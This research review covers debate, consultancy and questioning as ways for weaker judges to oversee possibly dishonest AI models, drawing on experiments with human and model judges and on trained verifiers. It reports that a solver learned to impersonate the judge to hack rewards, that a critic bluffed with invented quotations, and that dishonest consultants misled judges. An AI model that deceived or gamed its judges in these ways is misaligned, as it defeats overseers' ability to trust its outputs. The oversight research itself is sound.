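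They also ran one question in both protocols, which shows how an opponent can supply information that the judge's questions miss. The question concerned a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted to use them as scapegoats (the correct answer) or to cause trouble for the Americans. In the consultancy, the consultant argued for the second answer and kept returning to a line in which Pashkov says he favours any disturbance near the United States. The judge asked for a summary, the opening and closing lines of the story, evidence of Pashkov's private intentions, and the best case for the other answer. The consultant even quoted a passage in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table, but the judge never asked what became of it and ended at 60 per cent for the wrong answer.

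In the debate, the honest side quoted the later passage in which Pashkov leaves that invoice in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99 per cent confident in the right answer.

Careful questioning succeeded in a consultancy about a different story, in which people called changelings have their bodies adapted to other planets. The judge had to decide whether the main benefit of the adaptations was superhuman powers or efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, which was the correct answer. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted the fragment "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge noticed that the fragment was cut off and twice asked for the surrounding text, but the consultant supplied only the words before it.

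Another quotation mentioned a doctor "assigned to his case". The judge asked what case this was, whether changelings were usually willing, and whether anyone other than prisoners became changelings. After the judge asked for more missing text, the consultant quoted a law that let convicts serve one year as a changeling in place of five years of rehabilitation. The judge still assigned 65 per cent probability to the wrong answer. The judge then listed the gaps between the quotations by their position in the story and asked the consultant to fill them in order of priority. The text after the cut-off fragment showed that high pay had attracted few volunteers. The judge eventually chose the right answer, which Michael and colleagues call an atypical outcome for a consultancy.

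Asking for the text at a stated position works because the judge chooses the evidence instead of the consultant, and the system confirms the quotation. But it is slow, since reading a whole story at 500 characters per round would take about 56 rounds. In feedback sessions, participants recommended asking for longer versions of quotations, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned. They also advised judges to tell the consultant their best case for the other answer, because the consultant would then look for passages to disprove it and might expose a lie. They were less hopeful about asking for evidence on the other side, since a dishonest consultant can reply that there is none. This advice came from experience, and the researchers didn't test it separately.

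### Asking questions or only reading

Khan and colleagues compared interactive debate, in which the judge could question the debaters, with static debate, in which the judge only read a finished transcript. Human judges were equally accurate in both. This surprised the researchers, because interactive judges could direct the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. In a larger test with models as judges, the judges were less accurate when the transcripts included questions from GPT-4-Turbo than when they didn't.

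One possible reason is that the debates lasted only three rounds, so the judge could intervene only twice before the final arguments. Another is that the judge's confusion was rarely the problem. An honest debater's failure to address the judge's questions contributed to only 5 per cent of debate mistakes, while poorly chosen quotations contributed to 67 per cent. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better quotations but doesn't know which ones to ask for.

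The comparison doesn't show whether questions help in a consultancy, because both versions of consultancy in the study included them. In the static version, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person read the result. In the interactive version, the person asked the questions. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, so people's questions were apparently no better than the model's.

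Other evidence on the number of questions is mixed. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, model judges became more accurate. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive, and the researchers suspect that repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. But more rounds also bring more quotations, so the improvement may not come from the questions. Kenton and colleagues cut both protocols from three turns to one, which left the consultant no chance to answer questions about what it had said, and found no significant effect.

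In a preliminary experiment, Elasky and colleagues let the judge ask questions between rounds. They found no significant effect on accuracy and left the questions out of their main study.

The observations in favour of questions come from a pilot by Michael and colleagues, in which the judge initially couldn't speak. Judges had basic confusions that nobody addressed. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had dealt with a point, and their opponents could bait them into arguing it again. The debates also tended to end too early, because the debaters decided when to stop and the honest side overestimated how convincing it had been. The researchers therefore gave the judge a turn, but they report no accuracy figures for the pilot. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, which prevents debaters from stopping too early and may explain why questions made no difference in their study.

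The main comparisons therefore test different things:

| Study | Who asks questions in debate | Who asks questions in consultancy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | The judge | The judge | 84% against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, static | Nobody | GPT-4-Turbo | Debate significantly better |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive | The judge | The judge | Debate significantly better |
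| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Nobody | The judge, a model | Debate better |
| Elasky and colleagues | Nobody | Nobody | Debate better for three pairs of models out of five |

Khan and colleagues' comparison of static debate with interactive consultancy comes closest to testing an informed opponent against the judge's own questions. Static debate does better by roughly ten percentage points. None of the studies compares good questions with bad ones under the same protocol, so the lack of benefit from asking may mean either that questions add little once there is an opponent or that these judges asked unhelpful ones.

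### Problems the judge can see in full

In the story experiments, an opposing debater can help the judge just by quoting a line the judge hasn't seen. Much of that advantage might disappear if the judge already had the full story and lacked only the skill to use it.

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters and consultants saw an article that contained the answer. Five sets covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science and had no hidden article. The ninth combined text with images that everyone could see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as both debater and consultant, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B.

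Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy for all three types of task, but it did not always improve on the judge's unaided answers. On tasks with a hidden article, debate made every judge except Gemma more accurate than it was alone, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On tasks without a hidden article, debate significantly helped GPT-3.5 but not Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it made Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than they were alone.

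On problems the judge could see in full, debate beat consultancy partly because consultancy was harmful. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who listened to it could do worse than one who ignored it. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. They also suspect that judging debates was unfamiliar to the judge models, which had mostly been trained to answer questions directly, and that some training in judging might help.

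Researchers have continued to vary the gap between judge and answerer. According to Carro and colleagues, Sudhir and colleagues created a gap in 2025 by giving the two different access to tools. In the same year, Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in skill, but success became less likely in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

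### Positions the answerers choose

In practice, a model usually defends the answer it rates as most likely to be right or to be rewarded, rather than a side assigned at random. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have given on its own. The model's own answer was correct for 88 per cent of questions with a hidden article, 84 per cent of text questions without one, and 71 per cent of questions with images.

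In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to agree with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees is right 84 times and accepts all 16 errors. A judge who rejects half the errors, but also a tenth of the correct answers, is also right about 84 times but accepts only eight errors. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, the second judge rewards the model for half as many errors.

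Elasky and colleagues went further in May 2026 and let both sides choose their positions. The proposer defended its own solution, and the critic could agree or disagree. Elasky and Nakasako had already used this format in a forum post that February. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution in both the debate and the baseline. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

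The researchers measured the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 74 per cent of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 74 per cent, but its macro-F1 is only about 43 per cent. The results divided sharply:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge's success when solving alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
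|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but it remained significant. The last two changes were not significant.

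Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judges from accepting wrong solutions, for instance by producing an input on which a program failed. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. More advocacy alone didn't have this effect. With the larger Qwen models, adding a second independent consultant raised macro-F1 by only two points, which wasn't significant.

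### Judges that check and judges that summarise

These results don't show a minimum skill level for judges. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13 per cent of the puzzles on its own and gained a great deal from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 per cent of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

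Both parts held for the three pairs that benefited and failed for the other two. The critics in those two pairs were no better than their judges at classifying solutions. The judges also did less checking of their own once a critic appeared. The last column of the table gives the share of a sample of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking itself. For gpt-oss-20B, it fell from 82 to 31 per cent. The judge mostly reported that the critic disagreed, without checking whether the critic was right.

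Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems. The proposal is still useful because a developer can test both conditions on sample problems before relying on a critic.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the pairs that benefited, removing everything after the critic's opening position left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent criticism followed by a check, which may also help explain why extra turns and questions had so little effect in other studies.

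Human judges may behave differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for 507 people and several models on the same material. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after the exchange.

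People's accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but did not change significantly with consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its gain could be a drift back towards chance. Final accuracy is the fairest comparison, and debate leads on it by about nine points. The reported percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, which would give that difference a standard error of nearly eight points. The study is therefore good evidence that reading a debate improved people's answers, but weaker evidence that it improved them more than consultancy did.

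Results for the model judges varied. Without any belief written into its instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that change was not significant, and it also did worse after consultancies. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is no better than chance. Most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

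To create a comparable starting point, the researchers also told some models to hold a false belief. Debate then made some of them more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent correct, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that keeps the belief may be following its instructions rather than resisting the argument.

Combining people's judgements improved accuracy in both story and science experiments. In Carro and colleagues' study, the accuracy of groups rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when they voted after reading a debate and each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Khan and colleagues pooled several people's judgements of the same question, which raised accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. No voting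 method produced a significant gain for Carro and colleagues' model judges.

Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements made with at least 75 per cent confidence, people's accuracy after debates rose from 61 to 74 per cent. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, 65 per cent of judgements met the same threshold, and 94 per cent of those were correct. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the others for more checking.

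### Training against the judge

Training models on the judge's verdicts is a harder test than instructing them to argue, because training can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns high scores by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test of this. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, the model that wrote the solution also played a critic, who attacked it before the judge decided. The judge asked no questions in either case, so the experiment compares having a critic with having none. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure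 progress.

In the baseline, the solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

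That peak was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability is more valuable than the two extra percentage points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and it's time to stop training.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The baseline deteriorated fastest. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with a critic and the normal judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found. A rebuttal seems to be worth having when the judge can't tell for itself whether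 the criticism is sound.

This is because the critic mostly bluffed when it faced the weakened judge. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed it, even though the judge had the problem and the solution and could have checked the claims against them. A rebuttal let the solver point out the falsehoods, although the solver also resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

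Even with the normal judge, the critic won almost every exchange in early trials by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. Instructions weren't enough. A critic told to confirm correct solutions still learned to attack them, because it was rewarded only for defeating the solver. The drawback of the word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

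Other teams had mixed results in 2026. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar way and found that solutions became more accurate, while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that study's easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. Gould and colleagues approximated training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic contributed little.

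In a final experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic itself. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect the judge was too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. An opponent can therefore correctly identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince a judge that doesn't check its claims.

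## Experiments on how well judges choose questions

### When a little checking makes judges worse

A judge willing to check claims still has to choose which ones, and a bad choice can leave it worse off than checking none. In 2026, a researcher working alone posted an experiment on this to an online forum. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions that each required combining several facts about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. They debated each question three times, producing 318 transcripts.

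The judge was either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It saw only the transcript, but it could send a limited number of queries to a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. Each query had to ask whether the description supported an assertion, and the fact-checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

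| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The 70B judge was wrong in about 6 of the 318 debates with no queries and about 30 with two. The 8B judge's errors rose from about 59 to 83, and its smaller rises with one and five queries could be due to chance. The perfect score with 20 queries comes from only 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 7 per cent would judge all 39 correctly about one time in seventeen.

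The researcher then read the debates that a judge had got right without queries and wrong with them. In about 60 per cent of the 70B judge's cases, the fact-checker had undermined a true or nearly true statement by the honest side. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker replied "no" when it should have replied "not addressed".

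About 80 per cent of the 8B judge's cases went wrong in another way. The judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. In one debate about whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy, the dishonest side pointed out that a rival had kept control of some mountain passes, which could be true whether the economy had grown stronger or weaker.

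Erotetic logic, which the researcher didn't use, distinguishes the two failures. A query about the passes breaks the second clause of erotetic implication, which requires every answer to rule out some answer to the main question. A judge could catch this mistake by working out, before sending a query, what it would conclude from a "yes" and from a "no". If the conclusion is the same, the query is wasted. The query about the penalty may have been relevant, but the reply was false, and the Golden Path Theorem assumes true answers. That query also joined two claims, so even a correct "no" would have left open whether the Directorate had paid. Two separate queries would have avoided this.

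The experiment is small, and both Llama models date from 2024. A stronger fact-checker would probably make fewer mistakes of the first kind. The second kind doesn't depend on the fact-checker's skill, and the 70B judge was already less prone to it than the 8B judge.

### Putting a number on a question

In the blockade debate, hardly any single fact would strictly rule out either answer. Most facts only make one answer more likely, so a judge needs a measure that works with probabilities. The usual one is expected information gain, the amount by which a question should reduce the judge's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. Uncertainty is measured by entropy,

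H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the possibilities and *p* is the probability of each. An even choice between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a question is

EIG = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 1/2 to the invoice report being right, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. It asks, "Is the report right?" It also assigns a probability of 1/2 to the answerer being honest, and assumes that a dishonest answerer always says yes. The probability of a yes is therefore 3/4. After a yes, the probability that the report is right is 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. After a no, the report is certainly wrong, so no uncertainty remains. The expected information gain is 1 − 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.31 bits.

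The same method can compare asking this question with checking one invoice. For the checks in the next table, exactly one of the 1,024 invoices is bad if the report is wrong, and the answerer names the right order whenever a right order exists.

| What the judge does | What it assumes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Asks "Is the report right?" | The answerer is honest | 1 bit |
| Asks "Is the report right?" | The answerer has an even chance of being honest | 0.31 bits |
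| Asks "Is the report right?" | The answerer says yes regardless | 0 bits |
| Checks the order for a random invoice | Nothing about honesty | 0.0005 bits |
| Checks the order for an invoice an opponent names | The opponent finds a bad invoice nine times in ten | 0.76 bits |

A judge that maximized expected information gain would ask the answerer whether the report is true (0.31 bits) rather than check a random invoice (0.0005 bits). But the 0.31 figure depends on the judge's guess about the answerer's honesty, so the measure is only as good as the judge's model of the answerer. If the answerer is lying, the judge's confidence in the false report still rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The last row shows how much more informative checking an invoice is when someone else knows which one to check.

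Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give a version for answers that are sometimes wrong. If the true answer is yes with probability *p*, and the answerer gives the wrong reply with probability ε, the gain is

EIG = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − H_b(ε),

where H_b(*x*) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities *x* and 1 − *x*. With errors one time in ten, even a perfect halving question yields at most 0.531 bits instead of 1. This formula suits a careless answerer, whose mistakes are equally likely in either direction. It doesn't fit a liar, whose errors all favour one side.

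### How well models question a truthful source

Researchers have mostly measured question-asking in guessing games in which the answerer tries to tell the truth. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024), Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi had Llama 2 7B play Twenty Questions with eight possible items. They sampled several questions at each turn, calculated the expected information gain of each, and trained the model to prefer the more informative ones. On items the model had not seen in training, its success rate rose from 56.7 to 68.9 per cent, and the average number of questions in successful games fell from 7.1 to 5.2.

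Training the model only to imitate good dialogues made its questions more informative in successful games but lowered its success rate to 46.6 per cent.

Grand and colleagues found the same gap in a version of the game Battleship. One player could ask up to 15 yes-no questions about hidden ships and fire up to 40 shots, while a partner who saw the whole board answered. The researchers collected 126 games from 42 people, then had models play. Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model, could already have worked out the answers to 18.5 per cent of the questions it asked. This fell to 0.2 per cent when it proposed several questions each time and asked the one with the highest expected gain.

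But the better questions raised the shooting scores of Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o by only 0.02 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines hitting ships with avoiding water. When a program also kept track of which boards were still possible, and used them to choose shots and decide when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76. With this help, it beat the human players in 82 per cent of comparisons. People and GPT-5 asked about 8 questions a game and weaker models 14 or 15, so the number of questions is a poor sign of skill.

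The form of the question can matter even more. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify one of 858 everyday objects within 50 questions, without a list of candidates. With no restrictions on its questions, Llama 3.3 70B, the model that judged the forum debates, succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time. It asked yes-no questions 94 per cent of the time and often got stuck on near-repeats, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Its success rate rose to 80.0 per cent when the researchers barred it from asking the same type of question twice in a row, and to 97.4 per cent when they made it ask open questions, such as "What material is it made of?"

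Hutson and colleagues also estimated how much each reply changed a running list of the object's likely properties. Games in which this measure was one standard deviation higher were about 43 per cent shorter. The advantage of open questions is consistent with the weakness of the Yes-No Theorem. But the answerers in these games were trying to help, and a dishonest one could use the freedom an open question gives to leave things out.

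Written reasoning helps models choose questions when they have to keep track of the possibilities themselves. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) had models identify one of 40 cities by asking yes-no questions. Without a list of the remaining cities, Qwen3-8B won 8 per cent of games when it didn't reason first and 94 per cent when it did. Its average information gain rose from 0.17 to 0.41 bits per question. With the list, reasoning raised its win rate less, from 77 to 100 per cent.

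Newer models still have trouble when a conclusion depends on several missing facts. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (August 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems for which the researchers knew exactly which facts were missing. On logic problems, the models almost always recognised that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model correctly named the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer more than 40 per cent of the time when two facts were missing, or 20 per cent when three were.

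A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, a bad first question followed by a good second one led to enough information nearly as often as a good first question, with a gap of no more than five percentage points. Stopping too early did more harm, much as it did for the human judges who ended debates after one round. On medical problems, models were also less accurate when they asked the right questions in the wrong order, because an early finding determines which later findings matter.

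Huang and colleagues then gave one finished dialogue to several models and asked each to name the answer. Stronger models did better with the same questions and replies. This method is useful for oversight research because it separates a judge's skill at asking questions from its skill at deciding on an answer.

Training can greatly improve how well a model chooses questions. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) built a program that keeps exact or nearly exact probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected gain. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy the program's questions and, in some versions, its written probabilities. On a task that involved working out three hidden logic circuits by testing 18 of 24 possible inputs, the model's success rate rose from 0 to 93 per cent. Training it to copy a 70B language model or a program that asked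 random questions worked less well.

When Li and colleagues left one task out of the training, however, the model's questions on that task showed little sign of improvement. A judge that learns to question one kind of report well may therefore not get better at questioning another.

### An opponent that hides the item but doesn't lie

All these questioners could treat the hidden item as picked by chance. Cui, Ling and Ng, in *Game of Thought* (February 2026), replace chance with an opponent who picks the item that will take longest to find. Suppose there are three items, and each of three available questions separates one item from the other two. A questioner who always asks in the same order needs two questions if the opponent avoids the item that the first question would isolate. A questioner who picks the first question at random has a one-in-three chance of finishing in one, wherever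 the item is. The expected number falls to

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3.

For larger sets, a language model proposes three questions at each turn, and the system looks three turns ahead. It treats those turns as a small game, calculates how likely the questioner should be to ask each question so that the opponent can't exploit the pattern, and picks one at random with those probabilities. The table shows how many questions GPT-4.1 needed for the hardest item in each set. The figures for Game of Thought are averages over ten games because its choices are random.

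| Hidden item | Game of Thought | Highest information gain, all items equally likely | Model simply asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 136 common items | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| One of 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| One of 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| One of 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

The saving over the information-gain method is only about one question, but average performance is only slightly worse. When Cui and colleagues made some items more urgent to find than others, the worst-case improvement was larger, between 15 and 40 per cent.

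Their opponent can choose the item but must then answer every question truthfully. Each answer shrinks the list of possible items without removing the right one, so the search ends on the right item. If the opponent could lie, a single false answer could remove the right item, and the questioner would end up confident in a wrong one. The method suits a model that can choose where to leave an error but can't falsify the documents.

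*Lying to Win* (2026) describes a game closer to the oversight problem, in which a language model holds the secret and may lie about it. The model picks one of three to five objects and must stick to it while answering yes-no questions. Each turn, it also privately records its current object, so the researchers can compare its public answers with that record. But they fixed the questions in advance, so the game tests the model's honesty but can't be used to learn which questions would have exposed a lie.

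### Questioning people who may be lying

Psychologists have tested which questions help detect human liars. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed the two members of each pair about a lunch they said they had eaten together. Some pairs had been to the restaurant, and others had only prepared a story. The interviewers began with questions that a liar would expect. They then asked where things were in the restaurant and in what order events had happened, and had each person draw the layout.

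The liars' answers agreed with each other less than the truth-tellers' did, but only on the unexpected questions. By comparing those answers, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80 per cent of the liars and truth-tellers, and comparing their drawings worked best. Two people who haven't planned what to say about where the door was will probably put it in different places, but isolated copies of one model may choose the same place.

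*Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig and colleagues, 2006) tested when interviewers should reveal evidence. Each of 82 Swedish police trainees interviewed one mock suspect, who was either lying or telling the truth. Half the trainees had learned to ask questions that covered the evidence before revealing that they had it. Liars who don't know what evidence the interviewer has tend to make denials that it contradicts. The trained interviewers judged 35 of 41 suspects correctly (85.4 per cent), and the untrained ones 23 of 41 (56.1 per cent).

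In the invoice case, a judge who had already seen the clerk's signature on order 88 would ask who signed the order before mentioning that it had opened the file. Asking the question first adds no work for the judge and limits how much of its strategy the answerer can learn. But this works only if the judge has some evidence the answerer doesn't know about.

Later work suggests that these effects may be smaller than they first appeared. When Luke and colleagues trained American police officers in the same technique in 2016, the trained officers again did better than untrained ones, but they were right only about two thirds of the time. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Luke argues that small samples and selective publication can make signs of deception look much stronger than they are. Hartwig and colleagues had only 41 interviews per group, so the 29-point difference they found could easily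 be an overestimate.

Hard questioning can also damage true testimony. In Valentine and Maras's *The Effect of Cross-Examination on the Accuracy of Adult Eyewitness Testimony* (2011), adults watched an event on video, gave evidence about it some weeks later, and then faced cross-examination. Although they had no reason to lie, many changed correct answers, so their evidence became less accurate.

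Some of these techniques are harder on honest people than others. Someone who was at a restaurant can easily answer an unexpected question about its layout, but challenging a correct answer puts pressure on truth-tellers as well as liars. A judge that treats every changed answer as a sign of lying would penalize honest answerers that give way. Before using cross-examination on a model, an overseer could measure how often the model abandons correct answers under the same pressure. If an honest model does this as often as a dishonest one abandons false answers, withdrawing an answer is not evidence of lying.

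### Judges trained to question and check

A few AI systems already include a model trained or instructed to question another. *PICon* (2026) has a model interrogate chatbots that play fictional people. The questioner is told to assume that the identity is invented and to press for details that someone could look up. A chatbot that says it has a job must eventually name the company, its manager, the office and the route to work. This is a practical way to fill a commitment store, but its purpose is to find inconsistencies in a made-up character, not to decide whether a stronger model's claim is true.

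*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which one model defends an answer and another challenges it, then decides whether to accept it. The challenger sees the answer and the defender's stated reasons, but not its private reasoning. The system has no formal guarantee. The defender may argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and the challenger may miss a valid objection or reject a correct answer.

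*Learning to Adjudicate* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) measured what a trained judge's questions contribute. The task was to decide how well a product matches a shopper's search. Three copies of a model reported separately on the product's features, the shopper's intention and the shop's rules. If they disagreed, the judge asked each one a question, read the revised reports and decided. Training rewarded the judge for correct decisions and specific questions, and penalized it for revealing its own view.

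The fully trained judge was right 83.3 per cent of the time with questions and 83.1 per cent without, a difference of about 43 cases out of 18,710. After a simpler stage of training, when the judge had only learned to imitate examples, asking questions lowered its accuracy from 80.2 to 79.6 per cent. A further round of questions added almost nothing. These averages include the cases in which the experts agreed and the judge asked no questions, so the effect on disputed cases must have been larger. Even so, most of the system's advantage came from separate reports and a trained judge. The experts also had no reason to mislead the judge.

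The clearest success comes from a judge that learned what to check. In *VeriCUA* (October 2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues trained small models to decide whether an AI agent had finished a task on a computer. The judge lists things to verify, and a second model inspects the software. The judge then gives a verdict or asks for another inspection. Training rewarded correct verdicts, added a bonus if the judge reached them without an inspection, and gave a larger penalty if it was wrong without one.

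On three sets of tasks, a trained judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the true outcome 74.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69.6 per cent for the same model without the training and 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 with instructions and examples. Training raised a smaller judge's agreement from 50.5 to 71.6 per cent. The researchers had trained the judges only on desktop software, but the improvement carried over to phones and websites. Li and colleagues had worse results with new tasks, perhaps because their tasks, such as guessing a word and testing a circuit, differed more from each other than checking a phone app differs from checking a desktop program.

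One of Wang and colleagues' examples matches the advice of game-theoretic semantics, though they don't mention that theory. An agent had to add notes to every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of all the slides, and the inspection went on without a verdict. The trained judge asked for a slide without notes, found one and stopped. It had learned to attack an "every" claim by looking for a single counterexample. In another case, the trained judge named the menu that held the relevant setting, and the inspector found the setting in two steps. A request that named only the setting produced no result after nine steps.

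The inspector in these tests examines the software itself, so it never faces deliberately false answers. The training therefore shows that a weak judge can learn which checks are worth making, but not that it can learn to question an answerer that tries to deceive it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained or prompted a judge with erotetic search scenarios or Hintikka's interrogative strategies and then measured whether it judged a possibly dishonest model more accurately. Existing studies provide most of the components such an experiment would need.

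The main requirement is to change only how the judge picks its questions. The formal model in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has one rule for selecting the next challenge and a separate rule for accepting the claim. An experiment could keep the same separation by generating exchanges with different questioning methods and having the same model give a verdict on every finished transcript. The answerer, the number of questions and the documents open to inspection would also stay the same. The following conditions would separate the main explanations.

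| How the questions are chosen | What the condition would show |
|---|---|
| No questions | Whether questioning helps at all |
| At random from a list of relevant questions | Whether skill in choosing matters |
| By the judge, without advice | How well judges do now |
| By highest expected information gain, treating answers as true | Whether the standard measure survives lying |
| By erotetic rules | Whether the logic adds anything |
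| By erotetic rules, with a check required after each answer | Whether the benefit comes from the logic or the checking |

Under the erotetic rules, the judge would first write down the direct answers to the main question and the premises it accepts. It would confirm the presupposition of each new question and ask only questions for which every answer would rule something out. A second version of the experiment could train the judge to follow these rules, using rewards like those in *VeriCUA*, because instructions alone helped the judges there only a little.

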